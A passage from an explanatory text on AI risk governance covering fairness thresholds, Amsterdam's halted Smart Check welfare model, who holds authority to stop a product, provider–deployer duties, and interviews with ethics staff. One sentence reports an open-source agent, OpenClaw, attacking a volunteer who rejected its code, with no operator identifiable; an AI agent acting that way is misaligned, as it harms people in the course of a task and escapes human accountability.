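An average can make a harmful change look like an improvement. Suppose 200 of the invented firm's 4,000 applicants trained abroad. The current version of the tool wrongly rejects 80 applicants (2%), including four who trained abroad. An update wrongly rejects only 60, but 40 of them trained abroad. The overall error rate falls to 1.5%, which would pass a limit of 2%, but the rate for applicants who trained abroad rises from 2% to 20%. The criterion therefore needs a limit for each group as well as one for the total.

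Scores are still useful for organising a discussion. A team with 60 risks and a two-hour meeting can use them to choose which risks to discuss first. If an engineer rates a likelihood at 2 and a recruiter rates it at 4, they are probably assuming different things about how people use the tool, and finding out why they differ is more useful than recording the average. According to the toolkit, it is a starting point, and teams should consult experts and stakeholders about impacts they can't quantify.

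Multiplying the two scores becomes a problem when a firm uses the result to decide which risks to accept, for example by accepting everything below 12. The firm would then accept the 19% chance of catastrophe without discussion. It is safer to keep the scores separate and discuss every risk with an impact of 5, however unlikely it seems.

### Whether a right can have an acceptable level of risk

CEN-CENELEC's draft applies the formula of probability and severity to fundamental rights too. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptability but doesn't specify acceptable levels. An annex covers how to set criteria for interferences with rights. There is little experience to build on. According to *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, the EU had never used harmonised standards and the CE mark, a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU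 requirements, to attest to compliance with fundamental rights.

Critics object that a product's usefulness cannot justify even a small risk to people's rights, because the holder of a right can insist on it even when others would gain by ignoring it. By contrast, people accept a small chance that a kitchen knife will cut someone because knives are useful. Yet the British toolkit's "eager" level for fairness accepts a high risk of unfair discrimination where "exceptional benefits could be realised" and the team takes appropriate steps to reduce the risk. The people who suffer the discrimination may get none of those benefits.

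Amnesty International's *Algoritmebeleid kan nieuw toeslagenschandaal niet voorkomen* (2023), a Dutch report on government risk profiling, finds a high risk of discrimination when authorities use algorithms to look for possible offenders in policing, social protection and migration. Amnesty opposes using AI for decisions about people's lives in public services such as welfare, and a lower error rate would not resolve that objection.

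The usual reply is that most rights are not absolute, and courts have long had tests for when limiting them is justified. Under Article 52(1) of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a limit must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, be necessary and proportionate, and genuinely serve a public interest or protect other people's rights. EU employment law applies a related test to indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage. An employer can justify such a rule only if it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve that aim.

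The legal test differs from weighing costs against benefits. Suppose the logistics firm wants to reject everyone with a gap of more than two years because it expects them to need more training. More women than men take long breaks to care for relatives, so the rule could be indirect sex discrimination. In a cost-benefit calculation, the savings on training might outweigh the lost interviews. The rule would still fail the legal test, because the firm could use a milder measure, such as asking applicants about their recent training.

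The test answers much of the objection, but a provider that applies it to its own product is judging its own case. A court is independent of both sides and hears from the person whose right is at stake.

A provider also can't avoid the problem by demanding zero risk. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts says that completely preventing discrimination in algorithms is almost impossible, partly because it can only really be established after it has happened. Requiring zero risk would therefore exclude nearly every selection procedure, including manual ones. Weerts called it a difficult question whether governments should stop using algorithms for tasks such as fraud detection if they can't rule out discrimination.

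### How much reduction is enough

If some risk has to remain, the provider needs to know when it may stop reducing it. The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act required providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible", taking into account the state of the art. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, argue that this standard is unworkable, especially if regulators read it narrowly, and that it leads to neither a proportionate regulatory burden nor trustworthy products. They prefer a standard of reasonableness that lets providers consider costs and benefits and gives the people affected a say.

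With the invented tool, 20 people a year still lose interviews after the first recruiter's check. Suppose each further independent reading of the CVs costs €1,000 and catches three out of four remaining mistakes. The second reading saves 15 interviews, at about €67 each. The third saves about four, at €267 each, and the fourth saves about one, at more than €1,000. If the firm must reduce the risk "as far as possible", it can never stop, because another reading is always possible. A standard of reasonableness allows it to stop, but somebody has to decide what an interview is worth. If the firm decides alone, it sets the value of a loss that applicants bear, and it keeps the money saved by stopping.

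The final wording of Article 9 combines a test of technical feasibility with a test of what a provider can reasonably reduce. CEN-CENELEC's draft also softens "state of the art" by defining it as generally accepted good practice, which is not necessarily the latest research.

Later work has not settled the matter. *Risk, reasonableness, and residual harm under the EU AI Act* keeps reasonableness but gives precaution a larger role. It would match controls such as human oversight to both the severity and the uncertainty of a risk, so a provider could not use a lack of data as a reason to do less. Pavlidis (2026), in *The EU AI Act and the Rights-Based Approach to Technological Governance*, treats fundamental rights as central to the Act's risk-based framework, which suggests that they should take priority over calculations of cost.

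Part of the disagreement may be about the word "proportionate". *Between risk management and proportionality* examines whether the Commission's proposal used the concept of risk consistently. In risk regulation, "proportionate" usually means that the burden on companies should match the danger of their products, while in the law on rights it means that the burden on a person should not exceed what the aim justifies. A light check on a hiring tool could therefore be proportionate as risk regulation and still leave applicants with a disproportionate burden. It seems best to apply the test for rights first, and to use reasonableness only to decide how far to reduce any risk that passes.

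### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The city of Amsterdam faced most of these questions with Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications city staff should investigate. The fullest account is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The city gave the reporters several versions of the model. Data protection law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so it ran tests Lighthouse Reports had designed and returned the totals. The city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results, but the differences did not change the main findings.

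When Amsterdam investigates a social assistance case, it can request bank records and make unannounced home visits. More than half of its investigations into new applications found no wrongdoing. When the city began designing Smart Check in 2019, it wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find real errors in a higher share of them. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping vulnerable people out of debt, since anyone who is overpaid has to return the money. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

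The city chose a model whose predictions people can trace. The model used 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postal code. It learned from 3,400 past investigations. The city's data protection officer, a personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, did not. Its criticism led the city to use fewer variables and drop age, but in March 2022 the council still wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It called the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications are fraudulent. At that rate, finding 48 fraudulent applications means also scoring 1,552 other people. Open Research Amsterdam's *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam*,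 a page on a city research platform, mentions only the council's "valuable input".

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts rechecked those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

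How biased the model looked depended on the measure, as the figures from Lighthouse Reports for the first version show.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged people as a share of those who did not warrant investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
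| Wrongly flagged people as a share of everyone flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model treated Dutch applicants worse by the last measure. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

To correct the bias, the data team changed the weights of the training cases. Among the cases that deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western nationality. Among the other cases, it did the reverse. On the city's measure, the gap between the two groups almost disappeared. But the gap on the last measure grew, as did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, so the city went ahead with a pilot.

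In 2023 the city piloted the model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June to August, while the city's entry in the public Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists April to July. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants. The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than the old process at finding applications that deserved one.

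Part of this is fairly easy to explain. The model's cut-off was probably too low for ordinary applicants, because more than half of the training cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Raising the cut-off would have reduced the number of flags. Lighthouse Reports finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

Chance may have contributed. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. The rate for women is 22% higher, but the difference is only about 1.4 standard errors. With numbers like these, the pilot could not have established whether the model was biased against women. Whether to stop would then depend on whether the city had to show that the model was fair or its critics had to show that it was unfair.

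Before the pilot, the city had required the model to assess applicants without bias and to detect problems better and more fairly than caseworkers. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, acknowledged that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating, but wanted about 12 more months to improve it. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

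The people involved drew different lessons. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, thought the project was a fundamentally bad idea that no responsible-AI tool could fix. He had warned that equalising results for migrants as a whole could still leave migrant women worse off. He asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council was not surprised by the result and said her council had always considered the existing process discriminatory too. The council member Elisabeth IJmker thought the careful protocols had obscured political questions, such as when profiling is justified at all.

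Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, was uneasy for another reason. When the city stopped, it went back to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased. The city has promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, ruled out using AI to evaluate welfare applicants again but was still asking what the city had learned.

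By its own criteria, the city was right to stop. Berkers's point is a reason to correct the caseworkers' bias, but hardly one to keep a model that was no more effective than they were. It is less clear that the city should have judged the model by comparing it with caseworkers. The Participation Council objected to the experiment itself, and a smaller gap in the pilot would not have resolved that objection. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, which reports on a study of benefit recipients' views, recommends involving vulnerable groups in designing such systems. Amsterdam involved them but went ahead against their advice.

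### Responses when a risk is no longer acceptable

A complete stop is only one of the possible responses.

| Response | In the invented CV-screening tool | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict uses or users | Employers stop using scores for applicants with gaps | Somebody has to recognise those CVs reliably |
| Return decisions to people | Recruiters read every CV, and the tool only stores them | Recruiters have biases too, and may be out of practice |
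| Suspend | The provider switches off scoring until it has repaired a fault | Without a condition for restarting, the pause may end under commercial pressure |
| Recall | The provider disables the tool at all fifty employers | Employers may have copied the scores into other files |
| Retire | The provider ends the product for good | People may still need corrections and explanations |

Under the AI Act, a withdrawal stops further supply of a system, while a recall covers systems that customers already have. If the provider of the invented tool stopped selling it but left it running at the fifty employers, the provider would have withdrawn the tool without protecting any of those employers' applicants.

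The mildest response that brings the risk back within the criterion is usually enough. If the harm is serious and nobody knows the cause, it makes sense to suspend the product first, because a suspension is easy to reverse, whereas harm such as a lost job offer often can't be undone. The owner should set the condition for restarting on the day of the suspension, for the same reason that the criterion had to be set first.

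The British toolkit also lists "transference", or shifting responsibility to somebody else. One of its examples is telling users that they rely on the output at their own risk and must verify it. This may protect the provider in a dispute, but an applicant's risk falls only if recruiters check the scores.

Any of these responses requires a working alternative. The toolkit recommends having backups and procedures for bypassing or deactivating a system, and regularly reviewing the thresholds for using those procedures. It also warns that long dependence on AI can erode people's skills and make it hard to return to manual work. At five minutes each, reading 4,000 CVs would take the logistics firm about 333 hours a year. If nobody has that time, the firm can't really switch the tool off. It could test whether it can cope by having recruiters work without scores for one week every few months.

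### When people depend on the product

Switching off a product can harm people too. Suppose a hospital uses software that warns staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Without the software, staff miss 30 of every 100 cases, whatever the patient's skin color. With it, they miss 10 of every 100 among patients with light skin and 25 among patients with dark skin. That gap is unfair, but if the hospital switched the software off, staff would miss five more cases per 100 among patients with dark skin and 20 more among patients with light skin. The hospital would do better to keep the software, add checks for patients with dark skin and press for a repair.

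If staff missed 40 of every 100 cases among patients with dark skin, the software would leave those patients worse off than no software. The hospital should then immediately stop relying on the software for those patients.

This reasoning works for the hospital because the patients who bear the risk also get the benefit. It is much weaker for a fraud model, where the authority saves money while wrongly flagged applicants face investigation. It also doesn't justify leaving the gap in place once a fairer version is available.

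How quickly a provider shuts down a product also matters. If an AI captioning service closes, a deaf employee who uses it to follow meetings can lose access to her work overnight. But if the service is leaking private conversations, every extra week it runs exposes more of them. The provider could stop accepting new customers at once, warn existing ones and give those who depend on the service a short, fixed period to find a replacement. If the leak puts people in danger, the provider may need to shut the service down immediately.

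### Records and redress after retirement

Retiring a product does not undo the decisions already made with it. Applicants who lost interviews because of the hypothetical tool are no better off when the firm deletes it, and some may learn of the fault only afterwards. The firm therefore has to keep a contact point open, make sure nobody uses the old scores, and keep enough information to reconstruct past decisions.

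The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. Because the period starts then rather than at retirement, a system that an employer retires after nine years of use may have only one year of guaranteed documentation left. The minimum period for logs is six months, unless other law provides otherwise. An applicant who complains after a year may therefore find that the record of her score is gone, even though the description of the model still exists.

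To protect applicants' privacy, the firm could keep only the score, the tool's version and the final decision, and delete them when the period for legal claims ends.

The public record also needs updating when a model is withdrawn. The Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, which the city last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use. It still describes the favourable results from before the pilot, including that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. It does not mention the bias that the city found in the pilot. A welfare applicant whom the model wrongly flagged in 2023 would conclude from the entry that the model had been fair.

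## Who owns the risks

Amsterdam could end its pilot because one official had the power to do so. In many organisations it is unclear who has that power, or even whose job it is to look into a problem. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) quotes a practitioner who said that whenever something new came up, "we run into 'Whose job is this?'"

### Doing, answering, advising and stopping

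Responsibility for a risk has four parts, and different people can hold them. Suppose a CV-screening tool scores older applicants too low. An engineer repairs it. The product manager is accountable for the problem, so she must explain to her managers, customers or a regulator what she knew and why she acted as she did. The team must consult a privacy lawyer before it uses applicants' ages in a new test, but it may reject the advice. Somebody also needs the authority to stop the tool if the repair fails.

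Many companies record such roles in a RACI matrix, which lists who is responsible for doing a task, who is accountable for it, whom to consult and whom to inform. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) introduces a responsibility matrix for AI that sets out each party's role at every stage of a system's life.

A RACI matrix has no category for the authority to stop a product. The accountable person usually approves the work, so if that person has also promised customers a release date, nobody else may be able to prevent the release. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop. Under its definition, someone who can only recommend a stop or request a delay doesn't have the authority to stop.

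Each risk needs one named owner, because people who share a risk may each assume that someone else is watching it. The owner also needs real power over the product, or their only role will be to take the blame. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person responsible for every consequential decision, so that responsibility isn't lost in a committee, but they add that one person should not have to answer for a whole institution's failure.

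### A responsibility table for the CV tool

Article 17 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to set out the responsibilities of management and other staff. The invented provider could do this with a table like the one below, which also covers its customer and its supplier.

| Role | Does | Answers for | Others must consult it about | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product manager | Keeps the risk register and plans repairs | Each risk in the product, as its owner | Promises to customers | Any release |
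| Engineers | Build, test and repair the tool | Accurate test reports | Whether a repair is feasible | A faulty version, by restoring the previous one |
| Data staff | Calculate indicators and investigate alarms | The quality of the monitoring data | New data sources and thresholds | Nothing |
| Legal and privacy staff | Interpret the law and report serious incidents | Their advice and the reporting deadlines | Uses of applicants' data | Unlawful uses of data |
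| Ethics specialist | Talks to applicants and challenges risk assessments | A written opinion on each serious risk | Every decision to accept a serious risk | A release, for up to five working days |
| Senior executive | Sets acceptability criteria and budgets | The overall residual risk | Disputes that the others cannot settle | The tool at all fifty employers |
| Internal audit | Checks whether everyone follows the process | Its findings, to the board | Nothing, since it would later have to audit its own advice | Nothing |
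| Deployer | Reads CVs and decides whom to interview | Its hiring decisions and its recruiters' checks | Changes that affect its applicants | Its own use of the tool |
| Model supplier | Supplies the language model that extracts job titles | What the law and its contract require | Uses that its terms restrict | Its own service, and with it part of the tool |

The product manager owns the risks because she can change the product. She is also under the most pressure to release it, so the ethics specialist can hold a release without her consent. The executive can lift the hold, but only in writing and with a reason.

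### A bias alarm the day before a release

One way to test the table is to apply it to a hypothetical problem on the Monday before a release. The provider plans to release a new version to all fifty employers on Tuesday. The new version fixes the fault that loses the last job in some CV layouts, and it uses a newer language model from the supplier.

At ten in the morning, a data analyst runs the old and new versions on last month's 2,000 applications from six employers. Both versions put 40% of applicants under 50 above the line. Of the 400 older applicants, the old version puts 34% above the line and the new version puts 31%. The ratio of the older group's rate to the younger group's falls from 0.85 to 0.78, below the alarm threshold of 0.8. The new version's nine-point gap between the groups is about 3.4 standard errors.

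Three per cent of 400 is 12 people a month, or about 100 a month if all fifty employers are alike. The new version would therefore put about 23 older applicants a week below the line. Waiting also does harm, because the layout fault misreads about four CVs a week.

The analyst cannot stop anything, so she reports the alarm to the product manager and the ethics specialist at the same time. If she told only the product manager, the product manager could decide to look into it after the release. The product manager wants to release on Tuesday and fix the problem the following week, because a large customer's contract has a penalty for delay, but the specialist holds the release.

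The engineers suspect that the newer language model fails to recognise school certificates that no longer exist. They can't confirm this without the supplier, which has five working days to reply under its contract. They can combine the layout repair with the old language model by Thursday. The lawyer can't say by Tuesday whether the gap would be unlawful age discrimination, but she confirms that the customer's contract lets the provider delay a release for safety reasons. The executive is on a flight until the evening.

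The hold has to stand until the executive or a named deputy lifts it. If the release goes ahead unless she confirms the hold, a biased version could go out while she is on a long flight. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a rocket launch, in which the controllers ask every station in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket.

In this case the layout repair goes out on Thursday with the old language model, and the executive never has to overrule anyone. The provider tells the employers about the delay so that their recruiters can read the affected CVs themselves until then. Internal audit does nothing on the day, but months later it checks whether the analyst's warning and the specialist's objection were recorded before or after the decision.

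The hold is limited to five days because the specialist has a bias too. People will blame her for a harmful release but rarely for a late repair, so she has a reason to keep saying no. After five days, the executive has to make and sign the decision.

The power to stop also needs practice. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that a stop is a claim rather than a fact until someone has used or tested it. They do not want companies to compete on the number of stops, and consider it less informative than the number of decisions that changed after a challenge. The provider could rehearse by restoring the previous version for one willing customer on a quiet day.

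### Where to put the responsibility

Organisations mostly choose between leaving risks to the product team, creating a central office, appointing an ethics board, and dividing the work among three lines of defence.

A product team knows the product and can change it quickly. But it also has to meet the launch date, and it may not look for problems it would rather not find. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed a director at a large technology company who had never consulted its fairness team and denied ever noticing an ethical issue around a launch, although academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms. Lessons can also stay within a team. According to *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025), business units may deal with incidents themselves without telling the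 rest of the organisation.

A central office can compare products and spread what it learns. The British government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* recommends that an identifiable AI governance officer lead a team that includes security staff, lawyers, engineers and subject experts. The officer implements and oversees the processes, while senior leaders set the risk appetite. The toolkit's questions for project teams include whether those responsible have the right authority, staff and budget. That question matters because the description of the officer's role doesn't mention any power to stop a product.

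In US federal agencies, only the Chief AI Officer can waive the safeguards that memorandum M-25-21 requires for high-impact uses of AI, and the waiver must be justified in writing. Without one, a use that lacks the safeguards has to stop, which is the safer default. But these officers are also supposed to promote AI in their agencies, and the White House called them "change agents and AI advocates" in a fact sheet on the memorandum. If their success depends on adoption, they have a reason to grant waivers.

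An ethics board brings together people with different knowledge and is a good place to ask whether a product should exist. It is much less useful for day-to-day decisions, because boards meet every few weeks and many can only advise. In 2022 the ethics board of Axon, a US maker of Tasers and police body cameras, voted against a pilot of drones armed with Tasers. The company announced such drones anyway, and nine board members resigned. The resignations brought publicity, but a board can use this form of pressure only once. Axon then put the project on hold.

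A board of managers has more authority but less independence. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, has published a policy that sets up a Frontier AI Governance Board, made up of its top lawyer, its head of technology risk and two managers in charge of responsible AI. Of the twelve AI companies whose policies Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025, only G42 had a dedicated management committee for risk, and ten of the other eleven scored zero on this point.

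In the three-lines arrangement, operational teams own the risks, a second group challenges how those teams manage them, and internal audit checks both. Banks have long used this arrangement. From 2011, US banks' work on statistical models followed a supervisory letter, SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other regulators on 17 April, replaced that letter. It describes similar roles without prescribing three lines. Objective experts provide "effective challenge" throughout a model's life, and internal audit generally evaluates whether that work is rigorous instead of repeating it.

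The new guidance is a weaker template for managing AI ethics than it first appears. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. The guidance defines model risk by financial consequences, so wrongly rejecting an applicant counts as model risk only if the bank loses money. It also leaves out generative and agentic AI, so if a bank bought the invented tool, the guidance might apply to the scoring model but not to the language model that extracts the job titles.

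AI companies often don't make clear which line a person belongs to. Anthropic's policy provides for a Responsible Scaling Officer, but Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether this officer owned the risks or advised those who did. Of the twelve companies, only Microsoft explicitly named risk owners, delegating the authority to designated senior executives. Nine scored 25% or less on risk ownership.

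Three lines seem the best basis for the invented provider, with an ethics board only for slow questions such as whether to sell a union score. A provider with thirty employees can't staff three departments, but it can hire an outside specialist for the second line and an outside reviewer for the third. Kim and colleagues tried their method of outside review on a document-tagging tool at a large company and a housing-assistance tool at a public agency, and interviewed six experts about the method. The early results are positive, but they do not establish that a better process leads to less harm. That would require following many systems for years.

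### The argument for independent challenge

The second line is the expensive part of this arrangement, so it is worth setting out why anyone should pay for it.

1. People whose pay or reputation depends on a release have a reason to read unclear evidence favourably.
2. Evidence about ethical risks is often unclear.
3. The people who would suffer from a mistaken reading are usually not there to object.
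4. Reviewers who gain nothing from the release don't have the same reason to read the evidence favourably, so they will catch some of the mistakes.
5. So nobody should accept a serious risk until such a reviewer has challenged the assessment.

The first premise can hold even if everyone is honest, since the product manager may sincerely believe that more data will close the gap in the new version. The second premise holds for many indicators in this field, since a measured ratio of 0.75 can be compatible with a true ratio above 0.8. Because of the third premise, an ethical risk needs more challenge than, say, a budget overrun, which the finance department will notice without help.

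Premise 4 is the weakest. A reviewer on the company's payroll gains from a release if she owns shares or wants a promotion. She may also have absorbed the team's assumptions. Suppose the team and a reviewer working alone would each approve 40% of harmful releases. If their mistakes are independent, both approve 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of harmful releases. If the reviewer copies the team's decision half the time and judges for herself otherwise, both approve 0.4 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 28%. The invented logistics firm made its reviews less independent by letting its second recruiter see the first one's verdict.

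The main objection is that independent staff know too little about the product and have no power to change it. They may raise alarms about harmless quirks and miss a serious flaw in the code, and the product team may ignore their advice. There is some evidence that such advice is ignored. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of people who audit algorithms said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out.

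The Federal Reserve's definition of effective challenge addresses the objection because it requires expertise and organisational standing as well as independence. These qualities can conflict. A reviewer who works beside the engineers every day will learn the product, but she will also make friends and may then hesitate to delay their work. The guidance gives banks some choice over where to place reviewers in the organisation, since it treats the rigour of the review as more important.

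A company should probably give its independent reviewer full access to the tool and its data, let her run her own tests before she hears the team's view, and move her to another product after a few years. The team keeps the power to change the product, while the reviewer can demand a written answer and hold a release. Independent review is still worthwhile under these arrangements, but a company gains very little from a reviewer who lacks access or authority.

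### What must pass between provider and deployer

After release, two companies also have to share responsibility for the risks. The AI Act gives different duties to the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system, and each has knowledge that the other lacks.

| | Logistics firm (deployer) | Software company (provider) |
|---|---|---|
| Can see | Complaints, final decisions and how recruiters really use the scores | Patterns across fifty employers, if they send data |
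| Can change | Its own settings, staffing and checks | The model, the interface and the instructions |
| Must do under the AI Act | Follow the instructions, assign competent people with authority to oversee the system, monitor it, and suspend use and inform others if it presents a risk | Manage risks, monitor the system, correct or recall it if it breaches the Act, and inform deployers |

The logistics firm will usually be the first to see a harm and the software company the only one that can repair its cause. The Act obliges them to share some information, but it leaves many details open, such as how quickly the provider must answer a question about an odd score. The contract for the invented tool should therefore cover at least:

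- which figures the firm sends each month, for which groups of applicants, and how both companies protect those data;
- how quickly each company must respond to the other's alarm;
- how much notice the provider gives before it changes the scoring, and how long the firm may keep the old version;
- how the firm can switch off the scores and still reach the CVs;
- who pays when recruiters have to reread CVs and contact applicants;
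- that the firm may discuss faults with regulators, researchers and other customers.

The last term is easy to forget, but an ordinary confidentiality clause could stop fifty employers who each know about the same fault from discussing it with one another.

A contract can divide costs between the provider and the employer, but each keeps its legal duties. Even if the provider's terms make the employer responsible for all discrimination, the provider still has to manage the risks of its design. The employer can't answer a rejected applicant by blaming the provider. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) holds that governments likewise cannot shift their public responsibility onto suppliers.

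A company can also change roles without intending to. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, an organisation becomes the provider if it turns a system that was not high-risk into one that is. An employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants could therefore take on a provider's duties. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) recommends that organisations classify their role separately for each system and give every important system a named business owner. It includes subcontractors and "downstream providers" among the roles to check.

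### When the model belongs to somebody else

The rented language model may cause the invented tool to misread an applicant's CV. The applicant knows only the logistics firm, which deals only with the tool's provider. The company that supplies the model may not even know that it is used to read CVs.

*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) describes how accountability can get lost in such chains. When many people contribute to a result, each can blame the others. Companies can also blame a bug, pick a scapegoat, or claim a product's benefits while denying responsibility for its harms. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), based on interviews with people in industry, found uncertainty about who is responsible when training data that a company bought cause a fault in its system.

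Nguyen and colleagues go further and argue that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability impossible. Their 20-question test checks for conditions that have this effect, and it found 17 of 20 in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. In one incident the agent attacked a volunteer who had rejected its code, and nobody could identify its operator. The example is persuasive, but the argument is weaker for the CV tool, because the company that sells it under its own name is legally responsible for the whole product, including the parts it rents. Nguyen and colleagues also accept that accountability can become possible if the arrangement changes, for example if operators have to identify themselves.

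The provider has to answer for something it can't inspect. The AI Act helps by requiring suppliers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them documentation about the model's capabilities and limits, with an exception for some open-source models. It also requires a provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply. But a small software company may have little bargaining power with a large model supplier and may have to accept its standard terms.

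The provider should therefore rely on its own checks as far as it can. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, banks should validate and monitor a vendor's model even when they can't see its code or data. The invented provider could run the same 500 test CVs through the language model every night and compare the extracted job titles with the correct ones. If the model started turning "shift lead" into a clerical job, the provider would know by morning, even if the supplier hadn't announced a change. It could also insist on a fixed version with six months' notice before withdrawal, and keep a simpler program ready as a substitute.

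If none of this is possible, the provider can decline to use the model for that task. The product manager should record that decision in the risk register, because choosing a supplier that can't answer questions is a decision about risk.

### What ethics staff say about their work

A responsibility table describes who should act. Interviews with people who do this work give some idea of what happens in practice.

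Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations in late 2019, most of them in the United States. Eleven of the 26 worked on responsible AI as volunteers on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked alone. Most interviewees described organisations that acted only after bad press or legal pressure. Volunteers struggled to fit the work into their performance reviews, and some risked their careers to investigate possible bias in models about to go into use. One recommendation from a workshop on the early findings was to give people at several levels of an organisation veto power.

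In 2022, when more companies had ethics teams, Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Product teams were generally friendly, but the ethics staff couldn't require changes before a launch, and managers resisted advice that would delay one. Company targets rewarded revenue and user numbers, while the benefits of preventing a harm were hard to prove. Frequent reorganisations, which gave one intern three bosses in three months, broke up the working relationships ethics staff depended on.

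These conditions moved the risk onto individuals. One man left his company because he expected to become the whistleblower if a problem surfaced around a launch and saw nothing to protect him. Staff from marginalised backgrounds reported more pressure of this kind. The sample may understate the problem, because many of the more than 150 people Ali and colleagues approached declined, citing confidentiality agreements or legal advice.

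Some of this has improved. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025. Since about 2023, studies have reported more dedicated roles, oversight boards and routine fairness tests, and good documentation now counts towards some staff's performance targets. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they saw a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

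This work still conflicts with product launches, though. More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give it lower priority than other AI development. Teams are still understaffed, people burn out, and managers push back when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Start-ups find it harder than large companies to make room for it, which matters for a small provider like the invented one.

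Nearly all of this evidence comes from what practitioners told researchers. Only two of the 161 studies used controlled experiments, and about 80% included participants from the United States. The studies are good evidence that staff lack time and authority, but much weaker evidence about which arrangement would reduce harm to the public.

Incentives are only part of the explanation. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026) draws on interviews, held between October 2025 and February 2026, with 14 people who design or govern AI systems used against human trafficking. They often had strong ethical commitments but differed in what they recognised as an ethical problem. An investigator may look for evidence that supports a prosecution, while a support worker thinks first about the victim's safety. Some decisions looked purely technical, such as which features of an advertisement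 count as signs of trafficking, but the same features occur in advertisements for consensual sex work.

Fourteen interviews in one field can't show how common this is, but they suggest that the invented provider could give everyone listed in its table enough time and authority and still miss a harm that none of them was trained to see. This is a good reason for the ethics specialist to talk to applicants, and for the register to include concerns that the engineers consider merely technical.

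### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

People can lose their jobs in disputes about raising concerns over risks. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report of 9 October, gives two accounts of such a case.

OpenAI said it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and gave no further details about what they had done.

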